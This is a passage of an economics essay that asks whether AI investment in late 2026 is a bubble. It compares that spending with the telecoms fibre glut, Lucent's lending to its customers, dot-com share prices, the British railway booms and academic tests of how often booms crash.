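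People still dispute where the hundred-day figure came from. A US government report of April 1998 credited it to UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers, and it may have described only one network or a short period. Anthropic's measured growth of 1,100% a year could also be applied too broadly, and it is already out of date as a forecast.

### A glut that people argued about

By June 2001, about 95% of American fibre was idle, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Carriers objected that only *lit* fibre, which has working equipment at its ends, should count as supply. But even in the 10% of fibres that carried any traffic, carriers used only 10% of the channels, or 1% of the potential capacity, according to an estimate by the research firm TeleGeography reported in Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*.

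Other experts expected a shortage on the same network. In September 2001 the consulting firm TeleChoice called the glut largely a myth and expected customers to use up most of the available capacity on major routes within three years, according to eWeek's *Study* (2001). The network carriers had cooperated with TeleChoice's study. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* attributes much of the confusion to people who treated idle fibres, empty equipment slots and average traffic as the same thing.

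Prices were a better guide to whether there was a glut. One carrier reported that a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 calls had fallen from $12m in 1999 to $1.8m about two years later. Better technology would have lowered prices anyway, but such a fast fall of 85% suggests that sellers were desperate. Rents for several widely used AI chips were rising in the autumn of 2026, so by this test AI did not yet have a glut.

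The telecoms industry had more than 60 bankruptcies by 2002, according to Communications of the ACM. Level 3, a fibre company that had been spending about $110m a week on its network, survived, but its shares fell 95%. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) reports that much of the fibre lay unused for over a decade, until video streaming filled a good part of it.

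Fibre could sit unused that long because it stays useful for decades. If a cable lasts 25 years and lies idle for ten, its owner (probably someone who bought it cheaply in a bankruptcy) still has 15 years of use. A chip with a six-year life that lies idle for four has only two years left, and by then it competes with much better chips. Buildings and power connections would still be useful after an AI crash, but they make up only about a third of this year's spending.

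Short-lived chips would also make a glut end sooner. Unused fibre held prices down for years after companies stopped laying it. If companies stopped buying AI chips, the surplus would shrink within a few years as old chips became uneconomic to run. Investors would recover less of their money, but the industry could probably start building again earlier.

### Suppliers that lent to their customers

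Much of the telecoms equipment went to young companies that could not pay for it, so the makers lent them the money. Lucent, one of the largest makers, committed $5.7bn of credit to customers in 2000, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. Internet News' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel* puts the total credit Lucent extended at $8.1bn, about a quarter of its annual sales.

The claim at the time was that Lucent's loans helped real customers grow. The test was whether those customers could repay, and Lucent had staff to check this. According to Treasury & Risk (2002), sales teams ignored warnings about customers' creditworthiness because Wall Street wanted double-digit growth.

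Outsiders had less chance of noticing such lending. eWeek reports that equipment makers recorded it in many ways, sometimes as current revenue and sometimes in a separate finance arm.

Losses on individual loans could be severe. Nortel, a Canadian rival of Lucent, had extended $150m of credit to NETtel Communications, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2000. The highest bid for NETtel's assets was $21.4m. Lucent set aside $3.5bn for bad debts and customer loans over its 2001 and 2002 financial years.

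Lucent's loans were small compared with what suppliers have promised AI laboratories, but its borrowers were weaker. When those borrowers failed, Lucent lost both the loans and future orders.

### Internet shares around 2000

The case for overpricing is stronger for internet shares than for the railways. The economists Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson studied about 400 internet companies, which in February 2000 were together valued at roughly $940bn on sales of about $27bn. They calculated what would have to happen to justify that price, much like the reverse valuation of Anthropic. The average company would have had to grow faster than some of the fastest-growing individual companies of the past, and investors would have had to accept a return of about zero for decades.

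Those shares were priced at about 35 times sales, twice the multiple in Anthropic's November offering, which was 17.5 times run-rate revenue. Justifying Anthropic's price requires a very optimistic forecast, but a less implausible one than a whole industry of record-breaking companies.

Ofek and Richardson thought that pessimists could not correct the prices because it was difficult to *sell short*, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Prices fell once company insiders became free to sell. Robert Battalio and Paul Schultz disputed this explanation in 2006, finding that options were priced consistently with the shares, so pessimists could have used options to bet against internet companies cheaply.

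The economists Luboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi questioned whether the wider Nasdaq market had been a bubble at all. They argued in 2006 that uncertainty about a company's growth makes its shares more valuable. Suppose that investors want a return of 12% and expect average growth of 4% a year:

| Possible growth, each equally likely | Value of $1 of next year's cash | Average value |
|---|---|---|
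| 4% for certain | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| 0% or 8% | $8.33 or $25.00 | $16.67 |
| −2% or 10% | $7.14 or $50.00 | $28.57 |

The average growth rate is the same in each row, but the value more than doubles because very good outcomes add more to it than bad ones take away. If the bad outcome in the bottom row happens, the price drops by 75%, even if nobody made a mistake. The Nasdaq fell by a similar amount, 78%, between March 2000 and October 2002.

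The argument needs an independent check because it can justify almost any price. Raising the best case from 10% growth to 11% would double the value in that case to $100. Pástor and Veronesi checked the argument against the swings in share prices and found that the uncertainty it requires was high but plausible.

Their conclusion does not directly contradict Ofek and Richardson's, because the Nasdaq included Microsoft, Intel and other companies with large profits, whereas most of the internet companies had none. AI companies also include both kinds, and forecasts of Anthropic's revenue vary so widely that uncertainty alone could explain a fair part of its price.

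### Warnings that were early or wrong

In December 1996, Alan Greenspan, the head of the US central bank, asked how one could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed prices too high. The Nasdaq was then at about 1,300. It passed 5,000 in March 2000 and fell to 1,114 in October 2002. Selling on the warning therefore looked like a mistake for more than three years, though it eventually looked sensible.

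The S&P 500 was at about 744 when Greenspan spoke in 1996, and its lowest close in the crash was about 777. His warning came so early that investors who held the index from then on were still ahead at the bottom, even before counting dividends. Many of the companies that later failed had not yet gone public when he spoke.

Critics of Amazon were partly right. In 1999 the magazine *Barron's* put the company on its cover as "Amazon.bomb". In June 2000 Ravi Suria, an analyst at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, warned that Amazon could run out of cash within a year. Its shares fell about 94% from December 1999 to September 2001, and people who bought at the top waited about ten years to get their money back.

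But Amazon did not default. It had borrowed about €690m in February 2000, a few weeks before the market peaked, and made its first quarterly profit at the end of 2001. The critics who correctly called Amazon overpriced had often also predicted, wrongly, that it would default. Anthropic's share sales of November 2026 may prove to be similarly well timed to Amazon's borrowing.

Other sceptics misjudged the technology itself. Odlyzko recalls that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had. In the early 1980s the consulting firm McKinsey told AT&T to expect 800,000 American mobile phone users by 2000; the actual number was over 100 million. An investor who believed Krugman might still have avoided the crash, even though his prediction was wrong.

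### How famous crashes bias the comparison

The usual list of past bubbles contains only booms that ended badly. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) points out that the 1989 edition of Charles Kindleberger's *Manias, Panics, and Crashes*, a standard history, is explicitly limited to booms that led to a crisis.

Britain had an earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, which lists of bubbles tend to leave out. Share prices soared and then fell, and building costs came to about twice the estimates. In January 1840 the shares of one group of large lines were worth £14.9m, although shareholders had put in £18.0m. By the mid-1840s most investors were content. Average dividends from established lines rose from 4.4% in early 1843 to 7.3% in 1847, when safe government bonds paid about 3%.

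A historian writing in 1840 would have called that boom a failed bubble. Its success helped cause the larger boom of the 1840s, because investors remembered that the sceptics had been wrong. The two booms happened a decade apart in the same country and with the same technology, but they ended differently, so we cannot predict how AI investment will turn out by comparing it to "the railways".

In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You tried to measure how often booms end in crashes. They searched American industries from 1926 to 2014 and found 40 cases in which share prices had at least doubled in two years and had also beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of the 40, prices then fell by 40% or more within two years.

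Crashes were more likely after steeper rises. About 80% of the industries that had beaten the market by 150 percentage points went on to crash. But average returns after a boom were not unusually low, because gains in the industries that kept rising offset losses in the others. Even in the 21 booms that ended in a crash, prices typically rose another 30% before the peak.

Selection can distort a comparison. For example, someone who remembers all 21 crashes but only four of the other 19 cases would conclude that 84% of such booms end in a crash, when the true share is 53%.

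Nvidia's shares easily met the condition for a boom by 2024. They fell about 37% in early 2025, just short of a crash by this definition, and later reached new records. Nvidia is only an illustration, because the study covers whole industries. Greenwood and colleagues also found that crashes were more likely when prices were volatile and companies were selling many new shares. Both were true of AI in late 2026.

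### Which technologies produce bubbles

Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch avoided the bias differently in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019). They first chose 88 technologies from about 150 years and then looked at which had produced bubbles. Four conditions made a bubble more likely:

- nobody knew how the technology would make money, or for whom
- investors could buy shares in companies that did little else
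- many inexperienced people were investing
- the technology made a good story

Radio in the 1920s met all of these conditions. The technology clearly worked, but it took years to settle who would pay for broadcasts. The public could also buy shares in the Radio Corporation of America.

AI clearly meets the first condition, because customers are paying for it but nobody knows whether the profit will go to laboratories, chip makers or the customers themselves. It also clearly meets the last, because the story that machines will do most office work strongly appeals to investors. The second condition was only partly met while the main laboratories were private, and has been met more fully since Anthropic's shares began trading in November.

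The third is the least certain. Small investors can easily buy AI shares, but much of the money for data centres has come from the profits of large technology companies. Goldfarb had fewer doubts, and told *Wired* in October 2025 that AI scored eight on a scale from zero to eight.

A high score is a reason to expect share prices to rise and fall sharply, but much weaker evidence of overbuilding or default, because none of the four conditions compares capacity with demand. The scores also depend on judgement, and someone who already believes in an AI bubble will probably classify more investors as inexperienced than someone who doesn't.

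### Five gauges for AI

The analyst Azeem Azhar compares AI with past booms on five gauges, each rated green, amber or red. Nolan (2025), in *AI isn’t a bubble—but it’s showing warning signs*, explains that up to one red means a boom, two mean caution, and three or more mean a bubble. One gauge was red in November 2025. The readings for late 2026 below are rough estimates from the figures in earlier sections, not Azhar's own.

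| Gauge | November 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment against AI revenue | red: revenue covered a sixth of investment | red: an eighth to a sixth |
| Revenue growth | green, getting worse | green: OpenAI and Anthropic together about five times 2025 |
| Investment against the whole economy | green, getting worse | amber or red: four hyperscalers' plans equal just over 2% of US output |
| Share prices against profits | amber, getting worse | amber, probably improving |
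| Quality of funding | amber, getting worse | probably red |

Share prices are probably lower relative to profits than when Nolan's article appeared. The Nasdaq had risen only about 6% between that day and early December 2026, while profits at companies such as Microsoft had grown much more. Funding has become riskier, especially for smaller cloud companies and OpenAI, although Anthropic's record offering is evidence to the contrary.

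Two gauges are therefore red, which means caution. If investment relative to the economy also counts as red, the verdict becomes a bubble. The verdict therefore depends on where Azhar sets the limit for that gauge. Past booms give little help in choosing it, because no single limit would separate the telecoms failure from the railway success. Telecoms companies ruined themselves by spending a total of about 1% of one year's American output on fibre over five years. British railways took about 2% of national output in both 1838 and 1839, and succeeded.

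Five gauges with three colours each need ten thresholds, which is more than the number of well-measured technology booms. With that many thresholds to adjust, the gauges can be made to fit almost any set of past outcomes. Two of the gauges also use the same investment figure, so a single building programme can turn both red.

The first red appeared partly because Azhar changed how revenue was defined, replacing forecasts for 2025 with revenue from the previous twelve months. Past revenue is harder to dispute, but it makes a fast-growing industry such as AI look weaker than it is.

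The gauge that compares investment with revenue comes closest to the test that would have worked for the railways, but it needs to be read together with revenue growth, because the number of red gauges is almost the same whether revenue grows quickly or slowly. If investment stays at eight times today's revenue and revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, revenue will catch up in about 15 months. If revenue grows by 50% a year, it will take five years, by which time many of the chips will be obsolete.
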